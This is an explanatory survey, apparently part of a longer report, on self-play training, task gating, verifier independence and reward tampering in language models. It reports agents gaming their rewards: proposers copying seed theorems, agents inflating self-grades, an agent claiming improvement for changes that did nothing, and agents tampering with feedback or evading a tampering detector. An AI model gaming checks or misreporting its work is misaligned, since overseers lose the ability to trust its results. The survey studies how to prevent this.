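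Sundaram and colleagues tested the questions that had led to these promotions by training fresh students on them together with the hard problems. They then measured what share of unseen hard problems the students solved at least once in 32 attempts. On problems from the MATH dataset, students trained on the hard problems alone solved 9.6%, and adding the teacher's questions raised this by 9.3 percentage points. Using four times as much computation on the hard problems alone raised it by only 2.8 points.

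Teachers rewarded for moderate difficulty, as in many self-play systems, produced less useful questions. Sundaram and colleagues trained three such teachers, and students learned little or nothing from one teacher's questions. The three teachers' questions were also more repetitive. On a measure that estimates the number of distinct ideas in 128 questions, these teachers scored about 11, compared with about 35 for the untrained model and 32 to 35 for the teachers rewarded for progress.

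Only 33% of the questions that led to promotions had correct answers, compared with 55% of those from the teachers rewarded for difficulty. SOAR rewarded the teacher for improving the student, whether or not the answers were correct. Wrong answers may do little harm to a student that can't solve the target problems anyway, but they could do more to one that already solves many of them. On OlympiadBench, a set of problems that neither SOAR run had trained for, the questions from one of the two runs only matched those from the difficulty-trained teachers.

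Rewarding progress takes a lot of compute because each reward requires training at least one student. The reward is also coarse, since one more correct answer among 64 problems is a gain of about 0.016, already above the threshold for a promotion. Sundaram and colleagues reduced the noise by training several students on each set. But all 64 questions in a set share one reward, so a useless question gets as much as a good one. *GASP* (2026), a paper on another self-play method, makes the similar criticism that the signal can be sparse or noisy when the target problems are extremely hard.

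How developers measure progress also matters. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains AI tutors on their students' learning gains, finds that this reward can favour either teaching students or just telling them the answer, depending on how the trainer measures learning. For instance, if the final test repeated the practice problem, a tutor could do well by giving the student the answer.

### Estimating progress without training a student

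*CompassPlay* (2026) estimates a task's value without training a student on it. It uses *gradients*, which describe how the model's error on an example responds to small changes in its weights. If the gradient $g$ for a new task points in the same direction as the gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ for a set of reference problems, a small update on the task should also reduce the error on the reference problems. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two:

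$$r=\frac{\langle g,\,g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}.$$

Suppose the solver has only two weights and the reference gradient is (1, 0). A task with gradient (3, 4) gets 3/5, or 0.6. A task with gradient (6, 8) also gets 0.6, because dividing by the lengths keeps the proposer from earning more for a larger gradient in the same direction. A task with gradient (0, 1) gets 0, and one with gradient (−1, 0), which would make the solver worse on the reference problems, gets −1. Only tasks that the solver completes sometimes but not always can earn the reward.

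The researchers first tried this on Absolute Zero's programming exercises, using as the reference 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score was 58.4% on coding benchmarks and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% for Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the mathematics scores varied by several points between runs. Computing gradients took extra time, and when both methods used the same amount of computation, the leads shrank to about 1.0 and 0.7 points.

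*CompassPlay* also beat its own version of SOAR, which scored lower on coding than the untrained model. But *CompassPlay* ran that version only once and changed the original method in five ways, so the comparison is better evidence about how much compute SOAR needs than about its accuracy. Each round required 16 separate training runs and produced only two to four different reward values for 256 tasks.

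The method went wrong in a second experiment, on theorems in Lean. The proposer saw a *seed*, a theorem that the solver had already proved, and wrote a new theorem based on it. The solver's proof of the seed supplied the reference gradient. The proposer learned to repeat the seed, because that was the easiest way to match the gradient. By round 75, 96% of the theorems eligible for reward were near-copies of their seeds, many differing only in variable names. Under a difficulty reward, the share had fallen below 1% by round 40.

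The fix multiplied the reward by $1-J$, where $J$ is the fraction of all distinct words and symbols in the two statements that appear in both. An exact copy has $J=1$ and earns nothing. A theorem with a cosine of 0.6 and an overlap of 0.3 earns 0.42. Near-copies stayed below 0.5% from round 60 onwards, and the system used 40% fewer GPU-hours to solve as many theorems as the run with the difficulty reward had solved by its end. The final totals were close, though, at 2,031 of the 3,323 targets with the new reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward, and each was tested in a single run.

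Rewarding novelty alone also stopped the copying, but the solver solved fewer targets than it did under the difficulty reward. The reward had to favor useful theorems as well as different ones. In the coding experiment, where the proposer couldn't see the reference problems, the researchers didn't add a novelty factor.

### Letting managers set their own targets

Economists studied self-set targets long before language models. Soviet planners rewarded factory managers for meeting production targets, so managers had reason to understate what their factories could produce to get easier targets. A reform introduced in 1971 let managers choose their own targets but made the bonus depend on how ambitious those targets were. Martin Weitzman analysed the resulting incentives in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976).

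The planners propose a tentative target $\bar y$ with a bonus $\bar B$. The manager then chooses a target $\hat y$, and the factory produces $y$. The bonus is

$$B=\bar B+\beta(\hat y-\bar y)+\begin{cases}\alpha\,(y-\hat y)&\text{if } y\ge\hat y\\ -\gamma\,(\hat y-y)&\text{if } y<\hat y,\end{cases}\qquad 0<\alpha<\beta<\gamma.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the penalty for each unit of shortfall, not a discount. A delivered unit earns $\beta$ if the manager promised it and only $\alpha$ otherwise, so setting the target too low reduces the manager's pay. A promised unit that the factory fails to deliver costs the manager more than the promise earned. A manager who knew exactly what the factory would produce would therefore earn the most by announcing that amount.

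Usually the manager is uncertain. Let $m$ be the probability of missing the target. Raising the target by one small unit gains $\beta-\alpha$ if the factory exceeds it and loses $\gamma-\beta$ if the factory falls short. At the best target, these balance:

$$(1-m)(\beta-\alpha)=m(\gamma-\beta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\frac{\beta-\alpha}{\gamma-\alpha}.$$

With coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 2, $m$ is 0.5/1.5, so the manager chooses a target that the factory will miss one time in three.

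Applied to the payment module, $y$ could be the number of acceptance tests the repair passes. Suppose there are 90 tests, the agent is about equally likely to pass any number of them, and both the tentative target and its bonus are 0. The agent's average reward then depends on its target as follows:

| Target | For the target itself | For exceeding it | Penalty for falling short | Average reward |
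|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tests | 0 | 22.5 | 0 | 22.5 |
| 30 tests | 30 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 60 tests | 60 | 2.5 | 40 | 22.5 |
| 90 tests | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0 |

A target of 0 is certain to be met but earns less than a target of 30. Passing another test adds to the reward whatever the target, so the agent also has an incentive to do better work. The developer can encourage higher targets by raising $\beta$, or more cautious ones by raising $\alpha$ or $\gamma$. Weitzman recommends basing the three numbers on what a promised unit, an unexpected unit and an unexpected shortfall are worth to the planners.

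Weitzman's paper is economic theory and offers no evidence about AI agents. It also doesn't establish how well the reform worked for factories. Weitzman mentions reports that people at some factories had trouble understanding it.

The closest AI example is the reward that Shao and colleagues used for DeepSeekMath-V2. When the policy's analysis of its proof gets full marks, their formula can be rearranged into Weitzman's, with the policy's self-grade as the target, the verifier's score as the output, and coefficients of 0.52, 0.76 and 1. The break-even probability of a miss is then 0.24/0.48, or one half, so a policy with a 60% chance of a perfect proof does best by claiming a perfect one. But that policy grades a finished proof rather than setting a goal for future work. None of the other training systems described so far rewards agents this way, so it remains a prediction that the formula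 would stop them from setting easy milestones.

The formula works only if targets can be measured on a single scale. An agent can choose how many acceptance tests to aim for, but "read the README" and "reproduce the double charge" aren't amounts of the same thing. The rule can therefore discourage targets that are too low, but it doesn't help an agent choose the right kind of milestone.

Planners also tended to raise targets after a good year, which gave managers a reason to hold back. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models this trade-off between a bonus now and harder targets later. The reform reduced the problem by fixing the terms for longer, but didn't remove it. An AI trainer that raised the tentative target after every success might create the same incentive. Standard training probably wouldn't teach the policy to hold back, because it judges each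 attempt on its own reward. But an agent whose reward covered many successive tasks could learn to hold back.

### The outcome measure behind each rule

All of these rules need an outcome measure that the agent can't alter. Once the shaping rewards cancel, only the outcome reward remains, so an agent that judges its own repair can still receive 1 for broken code. In the bonus example, an agent that wrote the 90 tests could make them accept anything, promise to pass all 90 and earn 90, three times the best average it could earn honestly. A proposer that could edit the outside problems could replace them with ones its tasks already teach.

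Keeping the measure secret can also matter. CompassPlay's proposer could not change the reference proofs in Lean, but it could see the seed theorems, which let it earn reward by copying them. The coding agent can neither read nor edit the shop's acceptance tests, so they would avoid both problems.

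## Does filtering self-made tasks keep training stable?

Before any reward is given, developers can also control which self-made tasks the model trains on. In the most direct test, a simple filter prevented collapse under every reward tried with it. But the filter didn't make the tasks useful, and learning eventually stalled.

### A gate in front of the training data

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied the filter and the reward separately in *Survive or Collapse*. The filter, or *gate*, controls which of the proposer's tasks enter the training pool, and the reward determines what the model learns from them. They used a 4-billion-parameter model as both proposer and solver, on the Absolute Zero exercise in which the solver predicts a Python program's output.

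The gate runs each program twice and admits it only if both runs finish without an error and give the same output. With the gate off, every task the training system can parse enters the pool.

The solver makes 16 attempts at each task. Under the *grounded* reward, an attempt $a_i$ earns 1 if it matches Python's output and 0 otherwise. The self-consistency reward doesn't use Python's output and pays each attempt the share of the group that gave the same answer:

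$$R_{\text{self}}(a_i)=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}\mathbb{1}[a_i=a_j]$$

If 12 of the 16 attempts answer "7", each of them earns 0.75, whether or not 7 is right.

The proposer earns $1-\hat\alpha$, where $\hat\alpha$ is the share of eight further attempts that match a reference answer. The reference is Python's output if the proposer is grounded, or the output the proposer claimed when it wrote the task if it is ungrounded. By this formula, an ungrounded proposer could earn the full reward for an easy task by claiming a wrong output that the solver never gives.

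Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in an invented language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, MAX(ADD(x, y), NEG(x)) equals 4 when x is 3 and y is 1. The model had not encountered the language before, and every valid expression has exactly one value. The collapse also happened in this language, so quirks of Python can't explain it. The gate for this language rejects expressions that fail on a small grid of inputs, for example by dividing by zero.

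### The same rewards with and without the gate

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the simplified language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
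| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Pu and colleagues tested three reward combinations with the gate, and accuracy in Python rose from 0.14 to between 0.67 and 0.71 under all of them. They tested four without the gate, and accuracy fell below 0.01 under all of them. The gated models also got better at two related skills, working out a program's input and writing code, while the ungated models collapsed on both.

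The results in the simplified language are less clear. They come from 150 test problems, so each figure has a standard error of about 0.04. The gains with the gate could be partly due to chance, but the drops to 0.38 and 0.18 are too large for chance to explain.

### Two routes to collapse

Solvers trained with the self-consistency reward collapsed by agreeing on wrong answers. Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between this reward and the solver's true accuracy. Without the gate, the gap in Python reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, which means that nearly all the attempts agreed and were wrong. Once a whole group agrees, there are no differences in reward for GRPO to learn from, so it can't correct the mistake. The same kind of collapse happened in the simplified language.

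As the solver settled into false agreement, bad tasks received higher rewards than good ones, because agreement is easiest to reach when a task has no clear answer. The reward therefore did not limit the harm from bad tasks by scoring them low.

Solvers with the grounded reward collapsed because their tasks became ambiguous. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on side effects, on how Python displays decimals, or on an ordering that changes between runs. Suppose a program turns a set of three colour names into a list, and every order is equally likely. Even a solver that understands the program perfectly will match the recorded output only one time in six. The reward then depends mostly on luck, and training reinforces whatever the lucky attempts contained.

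The simplified language can't produce ambiguous programs, so the grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy even without a gate. A grounded reward can therefore be enough to prevent collapse when every task has a definite answer.

Running a program twice is also an imperfect check, because a program with two equally likely outputs would pass half the time. In these experiments, the check still excluded enough bad programs to keep training stable.

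### Why did a better-informed proposer speed up collapse?

Two of the ungated Python runs used a self-consistency solver and differed only in the proposer's reward. Both ended with accuracy near zero, but the run with the grounded proposer collapsed in fewer steps. Pu and colleagues call this the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*. They explain that a proposer with access to true answers writes cleaner, better-structured programs, which make false agreement easiest to reach. With the gate on, the same two rewards produced an accuracy of 0.67.

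This explanation is incomplete, because the gate also removes messy programs and yet prevented the collapse. Another possible explanation is the reward formula. A grounded proposer gets the most reward when the solver is wrong, which gives it an incentive to propose tasks on which the solver's usual answer is mistaken. A self-consistency reward does the most harm on those tasks, since it trains the solver to repeat its usual answer. An ungrounded proposer can get just as much reward by claiming a false output, so it has less incentive to find the solver's mistakes. But this doesn't explain why the gate helped either.

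The evidence for the paradox is also thin. It comes from one pair of settings, and Pu and colleagues mention no repeated runs. In the simplified language, the run with the grounded proposer ended at 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the run with the ungrounded one.

### Letting some bad tasks through

Pu and colleagues then let the gate admit each invalid program with probability $\varepsilon$, while still admitting every valid one. They tried seven values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1, using an ungrounded proposer and a self-consistency solver.

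At a leak of 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while its accuracy on separate output-prediction problems barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy on those separate problems was still 0.651 at a leak of 20%, but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

A developer who watched only a broader validation score, averaged over several kinds of task, would have missed even this loss of the skill the model was practising. At a leak of 40%, the score was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it fell below that only at 70%. The gap in training was the earliest warning sign, but measuring it requires the true answers.

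The leak rate can also understate the share of training tasks that are bad. If 90 of every 100 proposed programs are invalid, a 5% leak rate admits 4.5 invalid programs alongside 10 valid ones, so almost a third of the admitted tasks are bad. Because the proposer and solver share weights, training on those tasks can change what the proposer generates next.

Pu and colleagues contrast their result with Rad and colleagues' analysis, in which learning moves in the right direction as long as a verifier accepts correct work more often than incorrect work. In Pu and colleagues' experiments, training collapsed at a 40% leak, even though the gate accepted all valid programs and only 40% of invalid ones. They attribute the collapse to feedback between the proposer and solver. The comparison is loose because Rad and colleagues studied errors in judging answers, whereas here the errors were in admitting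 tasks, and the solver's reward never used the correct answer.

In a final test, they kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then let it leak 5%. This run matched the strict one until step 400, but by step 450 its accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict run. Yet the earlier run that leaked 5% from the start kept an accuracy of 0.668. Results probably vary a good deal between runs, so the thresholds of 5% and 40% are rough.

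### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that stability depends more on the choice of training data than on the choice of reward. They say that a strict gate is enough to prevent collapse, and that no reward they tested was enough without one. Their Python results strongly support this, but the claim is too broad.

The gate is an outside verifier. It uses the same Python interpreter as the grounded reward, so even the self-consistency solver trained on tasks that had passed the interpreter's checks. A reward rule could have some of the same effect as the gate. If it gave all 16 attempts at an ambiguous program the same reward, the solver would learn nothing from that program, as if the gate had rejected it.

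A strict gate also doesn't always keep training stable. Shafayat and colleagues used a self-consistency reward on mathematics problems with known answers, so a check for well-formed tasks would have removed few of them. Their model still collapsed after several hundred steps. Pu and colleagues trained for at most 700 steps on short programs, so their gated solvers might also have failed with more training or harder tasks.

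The gate also doesn't check whether a task teaches anything. In the theorem-proving experiments by Bailey and colleagues, a compiler checked every proof, but the proposer still drifted towards contrived "or" statements. The Python experiments in *CompassPlay*, which checked every task by executing it, suggest the same. In a single run where the proposer had no reward of its own, the model averaged 48.0% on mathematics, about the same as the 47.7% it reached with the difficulty reward.

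Even with the gate fully strict, the model in Pu and colleagues' experiment stopped improving after about step 440. It learned quickly for about the first 160 steps, while the proposer supplied new problems, then more slowly by reusing old ones. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, mainly because few were at a suitable difficulty. Loosening the gate didn't help, and Pu and colleagues suggest adding tasks from outside instead.

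### Bringing in outside material

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds a small set of human examples to R-Zero. The new system, R-Few, takes these examples from WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions from the web, and uses either 1% or 5% of the collection. Before writing a question, the Challenger sees between zero and five of the examples, chosen at random. The Solver trains on both human and self-made questions, but only those of medium difficulty.

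With an 8-billion-parameter model, R-Few averaged 55.1% on nine benchmarks using 1% of the examples and 56.7% using 5%, compared with 53.7% for R-Zero. General-Reasoner, which was trained on all of the examples, averaged 56.0%. With a 4-billion-parameter model, R-Few reached 50.7% at best, well below General-Reasoner's 54.3%.

The examples also seem to have limited the kind of drift seen in R-Zero's questions. One measure of the variety of word pairs in R-Zero's questions fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It later rose, but mostly because the questions became far longer. R-Few's questions stayed steady in length and variety over the same period.

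However, the human examples both guided the Challenger and gave the Solver extra training questions with reliable answers. Yu and colleagues don't compare R-Few with a model trained on the same examples without self-play, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from better self-made questions. R-Few also keeps R-Zero's unreliable method of labelling self-made questions by majority vote.

A document can supply both a subject and an answer. In a system from Meta, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, gave the Challenger passages from 20,000 documents. The Challenger writes a question and takes its answer from the passage, and the Reasoner has to answer without seeing the passage. For a question that the Reasoner answers correctly with probability $p$, the variance of its results is $v=p(1-p)$, and the Challenger's reward is

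$$r=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(v-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right).$$

The reward is 1 when $p$ is 0.5, about 0.82 when $p$ is 0.25, and 0.04 when the Reasoner always succeeds or always fails.

One passage gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the Challenger asked for the Moon's diameter. Later it invented a planet with perfect solar eclipses and asked how far the planet was from its star. The Reasoner had to use proportions to calculate the answer, which was the Earth-Sun distance given in the passage.

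In SPICE, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 43.9% on a set of benchmarks when the Challenger had documents and 40.7% when it didn't. The documents gave the Challenger new material, but SPICE's validity check covers only the format of a question. No program confirms that the answer taken from the passage answers the question correctly, so the Challenger can still write faulty questions.

The choice of reward mattered about as much as the documents did. Liu and colleagues kept the documents the same and tried four rewards for the Challenger. The model scored 40.7% overall with Absolute Zero's reward, 43.6% with R-Zero's and 44.9% with their own. These runs measured how much the model learned rather than whether it collapsed, so they don't contradict Pu and colleagues' result about stability. But they show that a developer with a fixed source of tasks still has to choose the reward carefully.

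### Stricter checks on richer tasks

A filter can check more than whether a program runs. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on planning problems, such as finding the cheapest mix of foods that meets a set of nutritional targets. The proposer writes a story, a mathematical version of the problem, and code that solves it. A separate program then builds the problem from the mathematical version alone and passes it to Gurobi, a commercial optimization package, to find the best possible value (*canonical verification*). A problem with no solution, or with no limit on how good a solution can be, earns no reward. The solver sees only the story, and much of its reward depends on reaching the value Gurobi found.

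The proposer's reward is a product of three factors:

$$R^P=R_{\text{valid}}\times R_{\text{correct}}\times R_{\text{struct}}$$

The first is 1 if Gurobi can solve the problem and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the proposer's own code reaches Gurobi's value and 0.3 if it doesn't. The third ranges from 0.2 to 1 and is higher for problems with more closely connected parts, up to a target size that follows the solver's ability.

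An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 90.3% of 1,492 outside test problems, up from 68.4%. StepORLM, which was trained on 50,000 annotated examples, solved 90.4%. Here too, the reward mattered even after verification, since replacing the proposer's detailed reward with a simple pass or fail lowered the score to 86.9%.

Gurobi checks the mathematics but not whether the story matches it. If the story leaves out a limit on working hours, the solver may model the story correctly and still get the wrong value. Jiang and colleagues rely on the proposer's instructions and the solver's results to keep the story and mathematics consistent. The solver failed all eight attempts at 55.7% of the verified problems. Some of these problems were presumably too hard and others badly described, but a second filter kept all of them out of training.

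Verified problems can also be needlessly complicated. In an example from the last round of training, a startup has to choose hackathon projects from nine categories at the lowest cost, subject to ten constraints. Three of the constraints require at least one project from each of three groups. Choosing the cheapest category in each group costs 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 units and also satisfies the other seven constraints. Those seven make the problem look harder without changing the answer, like the extra claims in the "or" theorems.

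An agent in a simulated environment can show that a task is possible by completing it, as Alice does for Bob. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer explores, chooses a task and carries it out. The system saves the final state, and the solver succeeds if it reaches a matching one. A filter rejects tasks that contain duplicate subtasks or mention an app or object the proposer never encountered.

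On AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that agents control through code, a 30-billion-parameter model completed 45.8% of tasks when it trained on demonstrated tasks. It completed 29.5% when the proposer wrote tasks without exploring and the most common final state among the solver's attempts served as the answer. The demonstrations probably improved both the tasks and the checks, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. It also can't isolate the filter's effect, because every compared version kept the filter.

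The full version of Explorer-Zero also rewards self-made milestones. The proposer marks subtasks as it completes them and earns a bonus for each one, while a solver that fails the whole task earns partial reward for the subtasks it reached. This raised success on AppWorld to 59.7%, close to the 62.7% of a model trained on human-written tasks. The bonus creates an incentive to add pointless subtasks, and the average number of subtasks per task rose from about 0.8 to 2.3 during training.

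Some evidence suggests that this wasn't just padding. The proposer made fewer calls to the apps than one that marked no subtasks, and a larger share of its actions contributed to the final result. It could still have divided the same useful work into more subtasks. The filter wouldn't catch that, because it treats two subtasks as duplicates only if they change the environment identically and their descriptions share most of their words.

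## How independent must the verifier be?

A verifier's access to evidence often matters more than which model it is. A verifier that checks the payment records itself is hard to fool, while one that reads only the agent's account of a repair can be wrong even if it is a stronger model than the agent. Even a fully independent verifier doesn't prevent an agent from choosing easy milestones, so developers have to control that choice separately.

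### Five kinds of separation

Developers can separate a verifier from the agent in five ways, and many systems combine several. The verifier may be the same model under a *different prompt*. It may have *different weights* but still train alongside the agent. It may have *frozen weights*, which training never changes. It may use *different evidence*, such as a shop's payment records instead of the agent's report. Developers can also *fix the milestone before work begins*, so the agent can't change the goal or its test partway through.

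An agent can collect unearned milestone reward by setting lower goals, setting more goals, writing a looser test or getting a lenient verdict. The table shows which of these each separation prevents when used alone.

| Separation | In the payment module | Lower goals | More goals | Looser test | Lenient verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompt | The agent's own model reviews the repair under a new prompt | Open | Open | Open | Open |
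| Different weights | A second model, also in training, reviews the repair | Open | Open | Open | Partly closed |
| Frozen weights | A model that training never changes reviews the repair | Open | Open | Open | Partly closed |
| Different evidence | A program sends an order twice and counts the charges | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Milestone fixed beforehand | The agent lists its milestones and tests before it starts work | Partly closed | Partly closed | Partly closed | Open |

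Giving the verifier a different prompt blocks none of the ways an agent can inflate its grade, because the same weights produce both the repair and the grade. Africa and Ting had their models write the grade in a separate step, and the models still learned to inflate it when the grade was the reward.

If the verifier and the agent have different weights, training the agent no longer changes the verifier directly. But a verifier that is still being trained might be rewarded for lenient verdicts. Freezing its weights, as Bailey and colleagues did with the Guide that scored theorems, prevents that. The agent can still learn which mistakes a frozen verifier overlooks, even if the verifier was accurate at the start. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor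 guide to its success during training.

Giving the verifier different evidence closes the last two routes only if the verifier runs its own test and the agent can't alter the result. The evidence can matter more than the number of models. In Pu and colleagues' experiments, a single model wrote and solved the tasks, and a gate that ran each program in Python was enough to keep training stable.

Fixing the milestones beforehand stops an agent from loosening a test it has just failed, or from adding "settings file opened" to its list when it gets stuck. But the agent can still write an easy list at the start, and if completing the list earns reward, training will favour easy lists. To close the first three routes completely, someone else must write or approve the list. The shop's acceptance tests meet this condition and also use different evidence, since the engineers wrote them in advance and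 a program runs them on the repaired code.

### One agent, three evaluators

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested how much an evaluator's evidence matters. They had an agent edit a web app to get more visitors to sign up. In each of six cycles, the agent proposed one change and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. The system kept accepted changes and undid rejected ones.

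A simulator counted how many of a fixed group of imaginary visitors would sign up after each change. The count depended on the page's size, the length of its text, the number of steps to sign up and whether the page had a clear sign-up button. The simulator ran on a separate network, and before every run the researchers checked that the agent couldn't reach it.

The experiment used the same agent with three evaluators. The self-verdict accepted any change the agent reported as an improvement. The judge was a stronger model that read the complete files, the edits and its own earlier verdicts, and was told to reject any change that lacked evidence. The outside evaluator accepted a change only if the simulator's count rose. Each evaluator had three runs, starting from an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

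| Evaluator | Changes accepted, out of 6 | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Best sign-up count | Final sign-up count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-verdict | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge reading the files | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outside evaluator | 2.7 | 0% (by definition) | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of its changes brought no improvement. When the agent judged its own work, the app ended 19% below the best state it had reached. In one run, the agent raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 by removing two sign-up steps, rewriting the landing page and dropping a verification step. It then added praise from other users, an email box and a customer's quote. These are standard ways to attract customers, but each one lowered sign-ups, which ended at 91.

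The self-verdict was a very weak form of self-grading, because it accepted every change with a favourable explanation. The result shows that the agent's claims carried no information about sign-ups, but not how well the agent would have done if asked to look for faults in its own work.

The judge was more selective, but four of the nine changes it accepted over its three runs (44%) lowered sign-ups, and it rejected three of the eight changes that would have raised them. It still accepted improvements more often than regressions (63% against 40%), so by Rad and colleagues' analysis of faulty verifiers, training on its verdicts would improve the agent, but slowly. However, every regression it accepted went straight into the app.

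Park and Choi then gave the agent a task whose success anyone could check by reading the files. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge made no mistakes on this task, so its earlier errors probably came from missing evidence rather than poor reasoning. An earlier version of the experiment supports this explanation, because when the researchers cut off part of what the judge could read, 17% of the changes it accepted on this task brought no improvement. Even on this task, half the changes the self-verdict accepted brought no improvement, because it never compared the work with the requirements.

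The size of the gap on the sign-up task depends on how the researchers built the simulator. The judge could measure the page's size but had no information about how much size mattered to the simulated visitors. If the simulator had rewarded praise from other users, the judge would have looked much better. Park and Choi reply that most ideas experts find plausible also fail to help in real website experiments, about two thirds by some reports. They claim only that the gap exists, not that it would be this large elsewhere.

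Outside evidence can also measure the wrong thing. When the agent removed an email verification step, the simulator counted more sign-ups. The judge rejected the change because it would only add unverified users, and a real business might well have agreed with the judge.

The outside evaluator worked almost as well when it gave the agent only a yes or no instead of the sign-up count, with an average final count of 110.0 compared with 113.0. Withholding the count could be useful in longer runs, where an agent that sees exact scores might work out the formula behind them.

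The experiment was a pilot with one agent model and three runs per evaluator, so the percentages are rough. It also didn't train any weights, so the agent made unreliable claims before any reward had encouraged them. An agent trained on the verdicts might learn to make its claims more persuasive.

### Judges that favour their own answers

A second model used as judge is also less independent than it seems, because language models tend to favour their own answers and those of related models. A model's tendency to favour its own answers is called *self-preference*. It is easy to overstate, since a good model that ranks its own answers highly may be right.

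*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, deals with this by comparing the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank a panel of other judges gives the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the panel did, even after the researchers accounted for answer order and how generous each judge was in general.

Removing the scoring rubric didn't weaken the bias. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced it by only about 8%, so hiding the names is unlikely to help much. The judges must be responding to something in the answers themselves. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links self-preference to how probable a judge finds the text, which would mean that judges favour answers they could easily have written.

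If so, a judge should also favour models that write in a similar way. *Who Judges Matters* summarises several studies from 2025 and 2026 that found this, both among related models and among models that merely behave alike. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text and found some self-preference in all of them, though relatively little in GPT-4o. Among models based on Alibaba's Qwen, judges favoured their relatives in nine of 12 pairings. This is weaker evidence, because nine or more would occur about 7% of the time if each pairing were equally likely to go either way.

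These biases affect training less directly than they affect comparisons between models, because GRPO compares attempts by the same policy. Suppose four attempts deserve scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the judge adds 0.1 to each because they resemble its own work. The group's average also rises by 0.1, so the advantages don't change.

The bonus does matter if the judge only passes or fails the work. With a pass mark of 0.5, the attempt that deserved 0.4 now passes. It also matters if some attempts resemble the judge's own writing more than others. Training would then favour those attempts, and the agent's work could become repetitive. The studies above compare answers from different models, so they don't show how large this effect would be among one model's attempts.

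### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

The same cancellation can protect training from an agent that tampers with its own feedback. Ordinarily, an action that alters the scoring system also alters the reward the agent receives for that action. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) avoid this by having the agent draw two actions independently from its policy. The agent carries out one action, $a$, while a supervisor gives feedback on the other, $k$, and training updates the policy using that feedback.

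Write $\delta(s,k)$ for the supervisor's approval of action $k$ in state $s$, and $c$ for whatever the executed action adds to the recorded score. The expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

The $c$ disappears because it depends on $a$, which the agent drew independently of $k$, and because the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$ averages to zero over the policy's own choices. The average is zero since making one action more probable makes the others less probable.

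Suppose an agent chooses equally often between repairing the payment module, which the supervisor rates 0.6, and editing the score file, which the supervisor rates 0. Editing the file adds 5 to whatever score comes next. In ordinary training, the repair scores 0.6 and the editing scores 5, so training favours editing. With decoupled approval, the editing adds an average of 2.5 to the score of whichever action the supervisor is rating, because the agent edits the file half the time. The repair then averages 3.1 and the editing 2.5, so the repair still scores 0.6 higher.

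Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return from apples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
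| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that couldn't gain from it and presumably bumped into the blocks by accident. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from using approval. An agent trained on approval considers only the feedback on its current action, so it has no reason to seek out the blocks. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The detector worked on agents that hadn't trained against it, but an agent that had learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time.

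The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the supervisor can accurately judge an action's long-term consequences before the agent carries it out. This was no obstacle in the experiment, where the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, but it could be very difficult for a long software task.

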